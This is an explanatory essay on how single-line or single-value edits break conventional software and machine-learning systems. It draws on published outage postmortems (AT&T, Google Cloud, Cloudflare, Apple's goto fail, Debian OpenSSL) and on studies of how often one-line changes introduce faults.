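# How easily a single edit can break a software or machine learning system

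## What counts as a single edit, and where one can be made

To test how much a large software system depends on any one line, one can delete the line, restart the system and see whether it still works. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2018) reports that over 30% of random edits to 22 programs left every test passing, despite software's reputation for brittleness.

A single edit is harder to define in a machine learning system. The system contains plenty of ordinary code, but most of what it does depends on numbers that a computer worked out from data, billions of them in a large language model. Nobody wrote those numbers one by one, and they aren't organized into lines that someone could delete.

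A single edit means deleting, inserting or altering one line, statement, setting or stored number. The definition is based only on size, so it covers both a changed digit in a date rule and a changed value among billions, though there is no reason to expect the two to do comparable damage.

### Source code and tests

Programmers write source code as text. A compiler translates all of it into processor instructions before the program runs, while an interpreter carries it out as it works through the text. This affects when a damaged line is discovered. If someone deletes the line that defines a name, a compiler will usually reject the program because later lines refer to something that no longer exists. Python, which programmers normally run through an interpreter, gives less protection. The *Errors and Exceptions* chapter of its official tutorial distinguishes syntax errors, such as a missing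 colon, from errors that appear only when the computer tries to execute the line. A Python program can therefore run for months with an error of the second kind, as long as no user does anything that reaches that line.

Tests are the other safeguard. *The Servers Are Burning* (Markowitz, 2018), an engineer's account of a small change that took down the dating site OkCupid, explains them using a function that finds square roots. The programmer writes the function, then writes more code to check that it gives two for four. A test suite is the full collection of these automatic checks. Markowitz at first thought the practice ridiculous because a person who writes faulty software will presumably write faulty checks too, a doubt that also applies to any result measured with tests.

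An edit is neutral if the program still passes its whole test suite afterward. Some neutral edits are harmless, but others do damage that the tests don't detect. Schulte and colleagues illustrate the harmless kind with a program that sorts the left part of a list and then the right part. Swapping those two lines doesn't change the sorted list.

### A filter made of rules and a filter that learns

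A spam filter is small enough to show where edits can go. In SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, each rule checks for one feature of a message and adds points to the message's score. The default threshold for spam is 5.0 points, according to LinuxSecurity's *SpamAssassin's New Year hangover*. One rule penalised mail dated far in the future, using the pattern `20[1-9][0-9]`, which matches any year from 2010 to 2099.

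The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind before giving up on them. Searching for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, reports Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, but the last few percent got very hard. So he collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts the program calculated, for every word, the probability that a message containing it is spam. When new mail arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral .5 and combines them:

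$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

Anything above .9 counts as spam. The web code for bright red, "ff0000", turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, although Graham never wrote a rule about colour.

Graham's program gets its table of probabilities from one round of counting, but modern neural networks need many rounds of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these networks as layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength called a weight. During training, a program runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds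 of thousands of chips. Developers often follow it with a stage that adjusts the weights to raise a reward, which is a score from human ratings or automatic checks. Once the weights are final, the training code is no longer used, and serving code loads the weights and runs the model for its users.

### Where the edit can fall

In an ordinary program, the edited line is part of what runs. If someone deletes SpamAssassin's date rule, the filter stops adding points for dates, and a competent reader could predict this by reading the rule.

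An edit to training code has no effect until someone retrains the system. Graham's program doubles its count of every word in legitimate mail, a deliberate bias to keep innocent messages out of the spam folder. If someone deletes the doubling, the table already in use stays the same. After someone retrains the filter, a word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail gets a probability of one half instead of one third, and thousands of other entries in the table change too.

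Training code can also be short. Andrej Karpathy's microgpt trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines (Karpathy, *microgpt*). His larger project nanochat, which includes a web interface, has around 8,000 (Willison, *nanochat*). A single line is a larger share of a short program than of a long one, and this code sets every weight in the finished model.

The third place to make an edit is in trained weights. The closest equivalent in Graham's filter is the table, and his printed examples show that the effect of changing one entry depends on the message. In one borderline spam, some of the fifteen words count towards spam and others against it, and the result is .9027, just over the threshold. Changing the stored value for "madam" from .99 to .01 lowers the result to about .001, so the message gets through. In a more typical spam, all fifteen words stand at .99, and the same change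 to one of them leaves the result well above the threshold. In a neural network, a given weight usually contributes a little to each of a great many outputs. A network is also much harder to read. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) points out that a human auditor cannot judge whether such a model is safe by looking at its code, because training has put the behaviour into billions of parameters.

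A single edit can also be made in the serving code, which in a spam filter is the code that reads incoming mail. Graham's program ignores case when it counts words. If the serving code lost the line that does the same, "Madam" would no longer match "madam" in the table. The filter would treat "Madam" as a new word and give it a spam probability of .4, which is mildly innocent. The filter would be worse even though every number in the table was still correct.

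The last place to make an edit is in the settings, which are easy to underrate. Drawing on experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a mature system may be at most 5% machine learning code, and that its lines of configuration, each a potential source of mistakes, can far outnumber its lines of traditional code. A chatbot's settings include instructions in ordinary sentences, which the serving code places before the user's message and no compiler checks. Graham's .9 threshold is also a setting. He thought its exact value would hardly matter, since few messages score in the middle of the range. He was probably right, although a threshold of .91 would have let his borderline spam into the inbox. That edit is neutral unless the test suite contains that message.

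### What "breaks" means

An edit can have four outcomes. The compiler or parser may reject it before anything runs. It may have no visible effect. It may cause an obvious failure, such as a crash. Or it may cause a silent error, where the system keeps running and produces wrong results without an error message.

For a developer, having the compiler reject a damaged program is close to the best outcome, because no user ever runs it. Researchers who measure mutational robustness, the share of random edits that are neutral, still count a program that won't compile as a failure. Their figures would be higher if they counted only edits that could reach a user.

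SpamAssassin's date rule was a silent error that shows the difference between a fault (a defect, whether or not anyone sees its effect) and a failure (observable wrong behaviour). A user warned in the project's bug tracker, under the heading *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, that the rule would start matching legitimate mail in 14 months. The developers corrected their working copy, but the correction stayed there for five months without reaching users, according to a later entry, Apache SpamAssassin's *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010). On 1 January 2010 the rule began to match most incoming mail, though nothing crashed. It added up to 3.6 points to each message, according to the project's own notice, *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010). A harmless message that had picked up 2 points elsewhere could now cross the threshold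 of 5.0.

Silent errors occur in conventional software as well as in machine learning, but people recognise them differently. A rule about dates is right or wrong for a given message, and once users complained, the developers could point to the faulty character. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) argues more generally that a conventional program fails at an identifiable line, whereas a neural network has no such line. That is a little generous to conventional programs, which can also go wrong without stopping anywhere, but it is fair to say that they can be repaired at a specific line.

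A learned filter makes mistakes even when nothing is wrong with it. Graham's missed nearly 5 in every 1,000 spams. If an edit raises that to 8, someone has to decide whether the filter has broken, and models will look sturdier in a study with a generous threshold. Edits to training code are harder to judge, because the resulting model should be compared with the one a correct run would have produced, and usually nobody has that model. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) similarly concludes that what counts as a correct result in the underlying software libraries depends on the operation, the data and the context, so no universal check can catch every silent error.

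Deleting a single line can disrupt training without stopping the program. In PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, each training step calculates a gradient, the direction in which to shift the weights, and adds it to any gradient left over from the last step. Calling `zero_grad()` clears the old gradient. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a training program without that call in its collection of silent errors. The program ran, but it adjusted the weights using noisy gradients.

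A falling loss is weak evidence of correctness in such cases. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports a loading step that swapped rows and columns in some of the weight matrices of OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so no shape check caught the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 after a correct load, but the loss then fell and the run passed its checks for stable training. The paper reports 61 problems across several models and training frameworks, of which 32 were silent. In an older collection of PyTorch faults, *torchtest2* (2026) counts 13 that stop with an error message and 9 that are silent. Both counts include only faults that somebody found, so they show that silent errors are common among known faults, but not what share of all edits would cause one.

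### Random, intended and worst-case edits

Who or what picks the edit also matters. Schulte and colleagues had a program delete, copy or swap pieces of code at random. Each of these deliberate small edits is called a mutation. Faulty hardware can also change numbers at random. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes defective graphics chips that flip bits during the training of language models, and reports 40 incidents that its diagnosis system handled at ByteDance.

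Developers choose a line to edit because they want the system to behave differently, and they usually test the result and often have a colleague read it. When Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, repaired its copy of the SpamAssassin rule, a developer judged the risk low because the fix was a "one character, minimal patch" (Launchpad, *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later*). Such care should make an intended edit safer than a random one, but an intended edit is also less likely to do nothing, because it changes a line that matters.

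The worst possible edit can be just as small. Changing "more than .9" to "less than .9" in Graham's filter would make it deliver spam and hide legitimate mail. OpenAI once made a similar edit by accident when it reversed a sign in its training code. An adversary would look for this kind of edit, which a random process would seldom make.

Studies of fragility measure different kinds of edits. Experiments that delete lines by machine measure random edits. Records of past changes cover the edits developers intended, except those that a test or a reviewer stopped. Incident reports cover only the intended edits that ended badly, with no count of similar edits that went fine. Only a deliberate search for the most damaging change measures the worst case. These results conflict much less than they seem to, because a third of random edits to a program can have no effect even if changing one particular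 character would break it.

Sensitivity to unusual inputs is a separate problem, because the system itself has not been edited. The National Academies note that a change to an image too small for a person to see can massively alter a neural network's output. Zhou and Sun, in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, argue that a single particle in the air could make a self-driving car's laser scanner miss an obstacle. Graham's filter once passed a spam that happened to contain "perl", "python" and a friend's surname.

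Biologists distinguish the two properties as mutational and environmental robustness, and Schulte and colleagues take their terms from biology. The two seem to share many causes in organisms, but that does not justify assuming they do in software. A neural network that makes a mistake because of a speck of dust in its input may still work perfectly well with one of its weights deleted.

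## Case reports: small edits that took down ordinary software

Companies that run large systems often publish a postmortem after a serious failure, explaining what changed, what broke and how engineers repaired it. The best postmortems show that a very small edit can stop a national network, and how much else had to go wrong for that to happen.

Engineers usually learn of an outage within minutes. Two of the best-known small edits in software history caused no outage. Each removed a security protection while everything else kept working, and the flaws lasted 17 months and nearly 20 months.

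### AT&T's telephone network, 1990

In 1990 AT&T carried over 70% of long-distance calls in the United States through 114 computerised exchanges, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper drawn mostly from press reports. In mid-December 1989 the company had loaded new software into all of them. The update changed how an exchange detected that a neighbour had recovered from a fault. Previously, the recovered exchange sent a message that it was working, and the neighbour double-checked. Under the new software, the recovered exchange simply resumed sending calls, and the neighbour treated the first call as the sign of recovery. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays this explanation from a report in the magazine *Telephony*, which attributed it to Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development.

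At about 2:30 p.m. on Monday 15 January 1990, an exchange in New York City developed a minor hardware problem. As designed, it signaled the exchanges connected to it to send no new calls, reset itself in four to six seconds and resumed work. When the connected exchanges received its first call, they began updating their records to show that New York was back. A flaw in the new software left the processor making this update vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged some of the processor's data, and it shut down to reset. A duplicate processor then took over, but another closely spaced pair of calls put it out of service too, according to AT&T's official report (1990).

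An exchange that shut down in this way soon restarted and sent calls to its neighbours, which failed in turn. About half the long-distance, international and toll-free calls on the network did not go through, according to the next day's New York Times report, *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990). Burke puts the total at over 50 million. When standard procedures failed, AT&T's engineers suspended signalling traffic on the backup links to lighten the load. This worked because the fault occurred only when two calls arrived close together. If calls arrive independently, halving their number leaves only about a quarter as many close pairs. The last part of the network cleared at 11:30 p.m., nine hours after the trouble began, and on Tuesday the engineers restored the old software.

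People who retell the story usually blame a single misplaced `break`. In the programming language C, `break` exits the nearest enclosing loop or `switch` block, which selects one of several alternatives to run. It doesn't exit an `if`. In Burke's pseudocode, the program checks whether a buffer is empty and reaches a `break` if it isn't. The program should have left only the `if` and processed the incoming message, but it left the whole `switch` block. It therefore skipped the step that sets up pointers to the message's optional data, then worked on that data anyway and overwrote information the processor needed.

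The story fits AT&T's account of damaged data, but the official report mentions only a "software flaw", not a `break`. The story was already in an anonymous message dated 19 January 1990, four days after the collapse. Gerald Baumgartner of Purdue University posted the message online a month later with the forwarding headers deleted, and Leonard quoted it in a reply. So the one-line version is plausible, and I would be surprised if a better one turned up, but its sourcing is poor.

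Even if this account is right, the line was not enough to cause the collapse by itself. It had run for a month without trouble, including the busy Christmas season. The collapse also required an exchange to reset, calls to arrive in close pairs, and neighbouring exchanges to be running the same software. Traffic that Monday was lighter than on a normal Monday.

### Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025

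Google's outage of June 2025 began with a quota check that developers had added to Service Control, the program that checks requests to Google's cloud against policies and quotas. The monitoring company ThousandEyes explains that the new code would run only when a particular kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the release, so the code lay dormant.

On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, an automated update put a policy with blank fields into the database that Service Control reads. The database copied the policy around the world within seconds, according to Google's report, which a customer, Ventrata, reproduced on its status page. Service Control then ran the new check in every region. The check tried to use a value from a blank field, and the program crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

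Cybersecurity News reports that Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and deployed a kill switch within 40. Turning off the quota check restored most regions within two hours. An overloaded database slowed recovery in the us-central1 region, which extended the incident to three hours, according to thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates*.

One extra line that checked for a blank before using the value would probably have prevented the crash. But the missing check caused no harm until the policy arrived, and the policy's blank fields would probably have caused none without the new code, so it is hard to say whether the code or the policy was the edit that took down Google Cloud.

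Cloudflare's outage is even harder to trace to a single line. Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, and one of its services uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine on its network.

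At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of an effort to make it more secure. The change let users see descriptions of some underlying tables that they could already access. But the query that built the feature file did not specify a database, so it began returning duplicates from the underlying tables, and the file more than doubled in length.

The program that routes traffic had set aside memory for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60. The longer file exceeded the limit, though doubling 60 gives only 120 and Cloudflare's postmortem doesn't explain how the file got past 200. The code that checked the limit correctly returned an error, but the next piece of code called `unwrap()`, a function in the programming language Rust that returns an operation's result if it succeeded and stops the program if it failed. Cloudflare (2025) dates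 the first errors on customers' traffic to 11:28.

The engineers then spent more than two hours pursuing other explanations. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, went down at the same time, making an attack seem more likely. At 14:24 the engineers stopped new files from being produced. They then queued an earlier file and restarted the routing program, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. Everything was working again by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

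At least four things could have prevented the outage: leaving the permissions alone, naming the database in the query, raising the limit, or handling the error. The permission change was the only edit anyone made that morning, and it was arguably less faulty than the query, the limit, or the error handling.

The outage was caused by ordinary code in the new version of the routing program, not by the machine learning model. The code crashed while loading a list of the model's inputs. Some customers were still on an older version, which didn't crash on the same file but silently gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

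### A language model's copying error, 2025

In *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (August 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier describes a language model that was refactoring code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. While moving code from one file to another, the model replaced a `break` with a `continue`. Both statements can appear in the same places in a loop, but `break` ends the loop and `continue` starts its next pass. Schneier reports that the change turned an error-logging statement into an infinite loop, which crashed the system. Presumably the program was meant to log the error and leave the loop, but `continue` sent it back to the top, where it hit the same error again.

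Of the outages here, this one comes closest to being caused by a single changed word alone. Still, the loop could run forever only after an error, so a test of the program's normal behaviour might have passed.

People rarely make this mistake because they normally move code by cutting and pasting, which leaves the text unchanged. A language model may instead write the passage out again, and it can alter any word in the process. A reviewer who believes the passage has only moved has little reason to reread it closely. David Leppik, a reader of Schneier's post, guessed that models make changes of this kind with over 99% accuracy, which would still leave one or two faults in 500 changed lines. According to Leppik, the tool's developer responded by letting the model copy and paste.

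Schneier classifies the incident as an integrity failure and thinks the general problem is much harder to solve than this instance. This failure was easy to notice because the system crashed. If a model changed a word in a security check, the fault could go unnoticed.

### Two security faults that nobody noticed

Apple's best-known fault of this kind was an extra copy of a line. When a phone connects to a secure website, the site sends a certificate that states its identity, then signs a message with a secret key to prove that the certificate is its own. Apple's code for checking this signature contained the following:

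```
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
```

Each step of the check stores an error number in `err`, with zero for success. If the number isn't zero, `goto fail` jumps to the end of the function, which returns `err`. C ignores indentation and attaches only the first `goto fail` to the `if`, so the duplicate runs even when `err` is zero, although it is indented as if it were conditional. It skips the rest of the check, and the function returns zero, reporting a valid signature whatever the site sent.

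The bug let an attacker who could relay traffic between a phone and a website pose as the website. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's browser Chromium, gave the clearest early explanation in ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014). He built a test site that presented a genuine certificate but signed with the wrong key, and affected devices loaded it without warning. Chrome and Firefox were safe because they used different code.

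The fault had been in Apple's phones since the release of iOS 6.0 in September 2012. Apple fixed it there 17 months later, on 21 February 2014, and on its Mac computers four days after that. Bland's *Finding More Than One Worm in the Apple* reports that the fault had by then exposed hundreds of millions of devices, although nobody knows whether an attacker ever used it. Apple's notice, *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6*, describes the repair as "restoring missing validation steps", which could be done by deleting one line.

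This single line broke the check on its own, on every device, every time the check ran. Other safeguards could have exposed it, but engineers disagree about how easily. Langley found that two common compilers gave no warning about the unreachable code, even with the option that is supposed to turn on all warnings. He thought a test would have been difficult to write because it would need a separate program to send invalid signatures. Bland, a former Google engineer, disagreed. The same algorithm appeared six times in Apple's file, so he moved it into one function and wrote a small test that caught the fault, within a couple of hours. Unlike Apple's programmers, he knew exactly where to look, but he is right that the test didn't require a separate program.

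The extra line would count as a neutral edit under any test suite that contained no bad signatures. Copying a line is also one of the random mutations that Schulte and colleagues made.

A developer accidentally removed a protection from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, while trying to tidy up its code. OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, makes secret keys from random numbers. A tool called Valgrind warned that OpenSSL was reading memory that no program had yet written to. The developer silenced the warning by disabling a line of code in both places where it appeared. As a comment on Financial Cryptography (2008) points out, the original complaint concerned only one of those places, where the line was unimportant, but the line was critical in the other.

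The damaged function receives a block of unpredictable data and its length, and it should mix both into the pool from which OpenSSL draws its random numbers. After the edit, it mixed in only the length, as *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains. For a typical key, the main input that still varied was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. An attacker could work through every possible ID, generate all the keys that Debian machines would produce, and look up the secret half of any key in use. The computation took hours to days.

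Debian's developers uploaded the faulty version of OpenSSL on 17 September 2006 and announced the problem on 13 May 2008, according to the official advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008). In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), an engineer describes finding the fault nearly a year before the announcement and not reporting it.

Restoring the line did not fix the weak keys generated while it was missing, some of which people had copied to machines that never ran Debian. Yilek and colleagues began scanning over 50,000 web servers four days after the announcement and found weak keys on 751. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers vulnerable at the start remained so. Companies that vouch for websites' identities also kept issuing certificates for weak keys. Fixing faulty training code likewise leaves the weights it has already produced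 unchanged.

A similar fault was discovered in 2026 at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues certificates. Its engineers needed to move secret keys between security devices from two manufacturers, so they wrote a temporary workaround in Python. A bug in the script cut a key down to a single byte, which has only 256 possible values, according to *Incidents in the news*, a post on the system-failure blog Surfing Complexity. The post focuses more on the deadlines and delivery delays that led the engineers to use a workaround.

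### How a small fault spreads

AT&T designed its network so that no single exchange could bring it down. Every exchange had a duplicate processor, and the exchanges monitored each other and isolated any that misbehaved. Duplicates protect against hardware wear because two components rarely fail at the same time. They protect much less against a software fault, since both copies contain it and the same messages can trigger it in each. The recovery procedure itself spread the trigger from one exchange to the next across 114 exchanges running identical software.

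Restarting a crashed program is normally sensible because it clears whatever went wrong in memory. At Google, the cause was in the database, so it survived every restart. According to besthub.dev's summary of Google's postmortem, the restarts also overloaded the database, because all the copies of Service Control came back and accessed it at once. The restarts lacked the usual precaution, randomised exponential backoff. With backoff, a program that fails waits before trying again, perhaps one second, then two, then four, and adds a random amount each time so that thousands of copies don't return together.

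Retries by people and programs can prolong an outage after engineers have removed its cause. Cloudflare restored a correct feature file at 14:30, but ten minutes later the page where customers manage their settings began to fail again. A backlog of logins and repeated attempts overwhelmed the system until about 15:30. During the outage, Cloudflare's diagnostic tools also added to the load by attaching extra information to every unexpected error. There were so many errors that this used enough processor time to slow the network.

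Retries may also have played a part on 13 November 2026, when the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide. Its telecommunications network had filled up with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A post on Surfing Complexity gives the working hypothesis that a new router installed at one site in El Dorado, Arkansas, caused the problem, but this was unconfirmed when the post appeared.

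An outage can also disrupt services that depend on the failed system. The software company GitLab made no mistake on 12 June 2025, but its services ran on Google's cloud and were disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review*. At Cloudflare the dependencies were internal. The login page needed a service called Turnstile to tell people from bots, so when Turnstile failed, most customers could not reach their settings. Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage at 13:05, well before they understood the cause, by letting two of the affected services bypass the new routing program.

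A large fault would spread in the same way, but a small one passes through testing and review more easily, so it is more likely to reach every machine before anyone notices it.

### Staged rollout and rollback

The standard way to contain a bad edit is a staged rollout. Engineers install a new version on a few machines, watch for errors, and extend it to more machines only if none appear. If errors rise, they can roll back to the previous version, and some companies have software that does this automatically. A feature flag is a setting that turns new code on for selected users, so developers can install the code everywhere but test it on only a few people.

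Google rolled out the new quota check in stages, but this didn't reveal the fault because the faulty code never ran during the rollout. The policy that later triggered the fault was not rolled out in stages and reached every region within seconds. Google's report, quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, concluded that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, where developers test changes before release. That seems right, provided that someone had tried a policy with blank fields while the flag was on for only a few projects.

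Cloudflare also introduced its database permissions gradually, which made the outage harder to diagnose because the feature file alternated between good and bad versions. The file went to the whole network within minutes so that the model could keep up with bots, which change their behaviour quickly. Cloudflare's engineers had in effect treated the file as data that they could send everywhere at once, though a bad file could stop the network just as bad code could. The company has since promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' files, and to build more switches for turning features off globally.

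At AT&T, every exchange had the new software by mid-December. The software ran for a month before it failed, so a cautious rollout over two or three weeks might not have revealed the fault. But if half of the exchanges had kept the old version through January, they would not have shut down when the calls arrived in close pairs, and the chain reaction would have reached far fewer exchanges.

Engineers ended all three outages by hand. An automatic rollback triggered by errors just after a release would have helped little at AT&T or Google, where the faulty code had been in place for some time before it failed. It might have shortened the Cloudflare outage by hours, because the previous file worked and the errors began soon after servers received the new one.

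These methods are nearly useless against silent errors. A staged rollout works only if somebody notices a difference between machines with the new version and machines without it. An iPhone with the duplicated line opened websites just as quickly as one without it, and Debian's weak keys encrypted messages normally. Finding such errors takes a test that tries to break the protection or a person who reads the code.

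### Why one line is rarely the whole cause

In most of these cases the faulty line was necessary for the failure but not sufficient, because several other conditions also had to hold. A line can also become dangerous without being edited. Google's quota check became dangerous when a blank field arrived, and Cloudflare's query worked until somebody changed the permissions around it. Testing an edit on the day of its release only shows how it behaves in the system as it stands that day.

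Postmortems also can't show how often small edits cause disasters, because they leave out harmless edits. AT&T's account doesn't include the number of other edits its programmers had made to the exchanges without trouble, and Burke thought the collapse was notable partly because failures on that scale were so rare at AT&T.

Even among failures, only some are explained publicly. Surfing Complexity lists nine incidents that made the news in a single week of November 2026 but reports no details of what failed in three of them, at Anthropic, United and Marriott. Apple attributed an outage that week to an internal update of unknown size. Companies are probably more willing to explain a failure when the cause is clear and makes a good story, as a single misplaced word does. Estimating the risk of a one-line change requires a project's complete change records.

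## Change records: how often a one-line change introduces a fault

Lucent Technologies kept complete change records for its 5ESS telephone switch software, which has millions of lines of code, mostly in C. Purushothaman and Perry used these records in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution* to test an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. Programmers often skip the review or the tests for a one-line change because it looks too small to go wrong, though most have heard of one that did. The paper repeats a story about a single altered character that cost a company 1.6 billion dollars.

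The researchers studied one subsystem with nearly 2 million lines of code. Over about ten years, Lucent's programmers carried out 31,884 modification requests on it, each a single task such as repairing a fault or adding a feature. The researchers counted everything one request did to one file as one change, which gave them 72,258 change records. Nearly 10% of these altered a single line, and about half altered fewer than ten. A one-line change in this study therefore means one line in one file, though the same request could have altered other files too. The average request altered more than two files.

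### How the study counted faults

Nobody had marked which changes were faulty, so Purushothaman and Perry worked it out from later repairs. They treated a request as a repair if its description contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "fail". If a repair changed lines that an earlier request had also changed, they counted the earlier change as faulty. For example, if a programmer shortened a time limit from 30 seconds to 3 and a colleague's "fix" later restored the 30, the first change would count as faulty.

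This method misses any damage that a change did elsewhere. If the shorter limit makes another part of the program fail, and the colleague repairs that part instead, the first change isn't counted as faulty. The count would probably also miss Cloudflare's permission change, which broke a query that nobody had touched, and any fault that nobody noticed. The method can also wrongly count a change as faulty, because the repair may concern something that was already wrong with the line. The researchers ruled this out after seeing no sign of it in some sample data, but the true rate could still be higher or lower than the one they report.

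They found that under 4% of one-line changes introduced a fault. The rate was about 2% for inserting a line and nearly 5% for modifying one. It rose with the size of the change, to about 50% for changes of over 500 lines. The industry expert could be right about this project only if the method missed more than nine in ten faults.

Line for line, though, small changes were riskier. If each line in a 500-line change carried a 4% risk, the change would almost always introduce a fault. A 50% rate for the whole change works out to only about 0.14% per line. One likely reason is that a one-line modification alters something the rest of the program already relies on, while most lines in a big change are new. Modifications caused more faults than insertions in changes of fewer than five lines, but insertions caused more in large changes, perhaps because programmers take more care with existing code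 than with new code.

The study's finding on deletions is the most relevant to whether removing one line can break a system, but it is also the study's weakest. The researchers found no credible evidence that deleting fewer than ten lines caused faults. The abstract of their journal version, *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (2005), makes the stronger claim that deletions of up to 10 lines "did not cause faults". But pure deletions made up only 3% of all changes, and the method is badly suited to detecting faults they cause. It relies on a later repair touching a line that an earlier change altered, and a deletion leaves no line to touch. If a programmer deletes a line that the program needs and a colleague puts it back, the repair looks like an ordinary insertion. The conference paper describes no other way of linking the repair to the deletion. Programmers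 also delete lines that they believe the program no longer needs, so even a perfect count would be a poor guide to the effect of deleting lines at random.

Like other change records, Lucent's cover only intended edits that got past testing and review. Purushothaman and Perry credit the low rate partly to Lucent's code inspections and walkthroughs, in which colleagues review a program together. They cite earlier work by Gerald Weinberg suggesting that one-line changes go wrong very often without inspections. The expert's 50% may have been fair for a less careful company. The researchers say they don't know how well a large telephone switch represents smaller systems or other kinds of software.

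### From a 4% fault rate to a rare outage

Even 4% adds up quickly. Take a team that makes 100 one-line changes a week, and assume that each has an independent 4% chance of introducing a fault. The chance of at least one fault in $n$ changes is

$$1 - 0.96^n$$

which passes one half at the 17th change. At 20 changes a day, that is Monday afternoon. By the end of Friday the chance is 98%, and over a year the team should expect about 200 faults.

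The same team might still go a year without a serious outage. Many faults are minor, such as a misplaced button or a badly worded message. Others are in code that hardly anyone runs, and the worst ones often cause trouble only after several other things go wrong, as in the AT&T collapse. If one fault in 200 led to an outage, the team would have about one outage a year, or one for every 5,000 changes. The one-in-200 rate is an assumption, because the Lucent study counted repairs, not outages.

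### Counts from other projects

A standard research method, known as SZZ, traces a repair back to the last change to the same lines. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues applied versions of it to six open-source projects, including Mozilla and the database PostgreSQL, and found that about 20% of changes introduced a fault. They also had data from a commercial telephone switch with tens of millions of lines of code, where 2.5% of changes introduced a fault.

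The two figures measure different things, so better engineering can't explain the whole gap between them. For the switch, the researchers used only changes that the company had shipped as software updates, which it checked with particular care. When an update failed, the company's experts investigated and identified the change responsible. A fault that never made an update fail didn't count, whereas in the open-source projects any later repair could count against a change.

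Some projects now record which change caused a fault, so researchers don't have to infer it from shared lines. Firefox's developers do this in their bug tracker. In *RippleGUItester*, Su, Pradel and Chen (2026) examined 97,347 changes that Firefox accepted between May 2019 and January 2025 and found that 11,910 (12.2%) had introduced new faults. All had passed automated tests and code review. The researchers consider the figure conservative because people never discover some faults and never trace others to a cause.

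The links also show the kind of damage that the Lucent method misses. One Firefox developer restored a missing scrollbar on the settings page, and the search box then began to shift whenever a search found nothing. Another repair corrected the address at which the passwords page opened, but the page then opened inside a small pop-up if the user reached it from a login window. A tester checking either repair would have had little reason to try the steps that exposed the new fault.

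Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have had a similar habit since 2013. According to *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), they mark a repair with a line that begins "Fixes:" and names the faulty commit, or recorded change. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) counts follow-up fixes to kernel commits from 2021 to 2025. Every 1,000 ordinary commits had 76 follow-ups within 180 days and 124 within two years. Some commits may need several follow-ups, so these figures aren't quite percentages of faulty commits. They do show how much a fault rate depends on how long researchers wait for fixes to appear.

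The share of fault repairs at Lucent that led to further faults was probably lower than the nearly 40% that Purushothaman and Perry report. Their figure seems to come from a chart of lines that programmers changed more than once, which would leave out every repair that nobody needed to touch again. Studies of other systems also found lower rates. Yin and colleagues, as cited by Kamei and colleagues, found that 14.8 to 24.2% of fixes in four operating systems were incorrect and affected users. In the kernel there were only 77 follow-ups for every 1,000 fixes over two years, fewer than for ordinary commits, mainly because fixes are small, with a median of 6 lines against 15. Repairing code still seems riskier than other work of the same size, since *Security Fix Dynamics* finds that fixes of up to 320 lines need 10 to 50% more follow-ups than other commits of similar size.

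None of these later figures is for one-line changes alone, so Lucent's 4% remains the best direct measurement. One-line changes are still common. *An Empirical Study of Token-based Micro Commits* (2024) found that they made up 6 to 8% of commits in four large open-source projects, not far below Lucent's 10%. The paper argues that lines are a crude unit, because adding the one word `static` can change several lines. It proposes counting tokens, the individual words and symbols of a program, instead. Only about 40 to 50% of the commits that added and removed at most five tokens were one-line commits.

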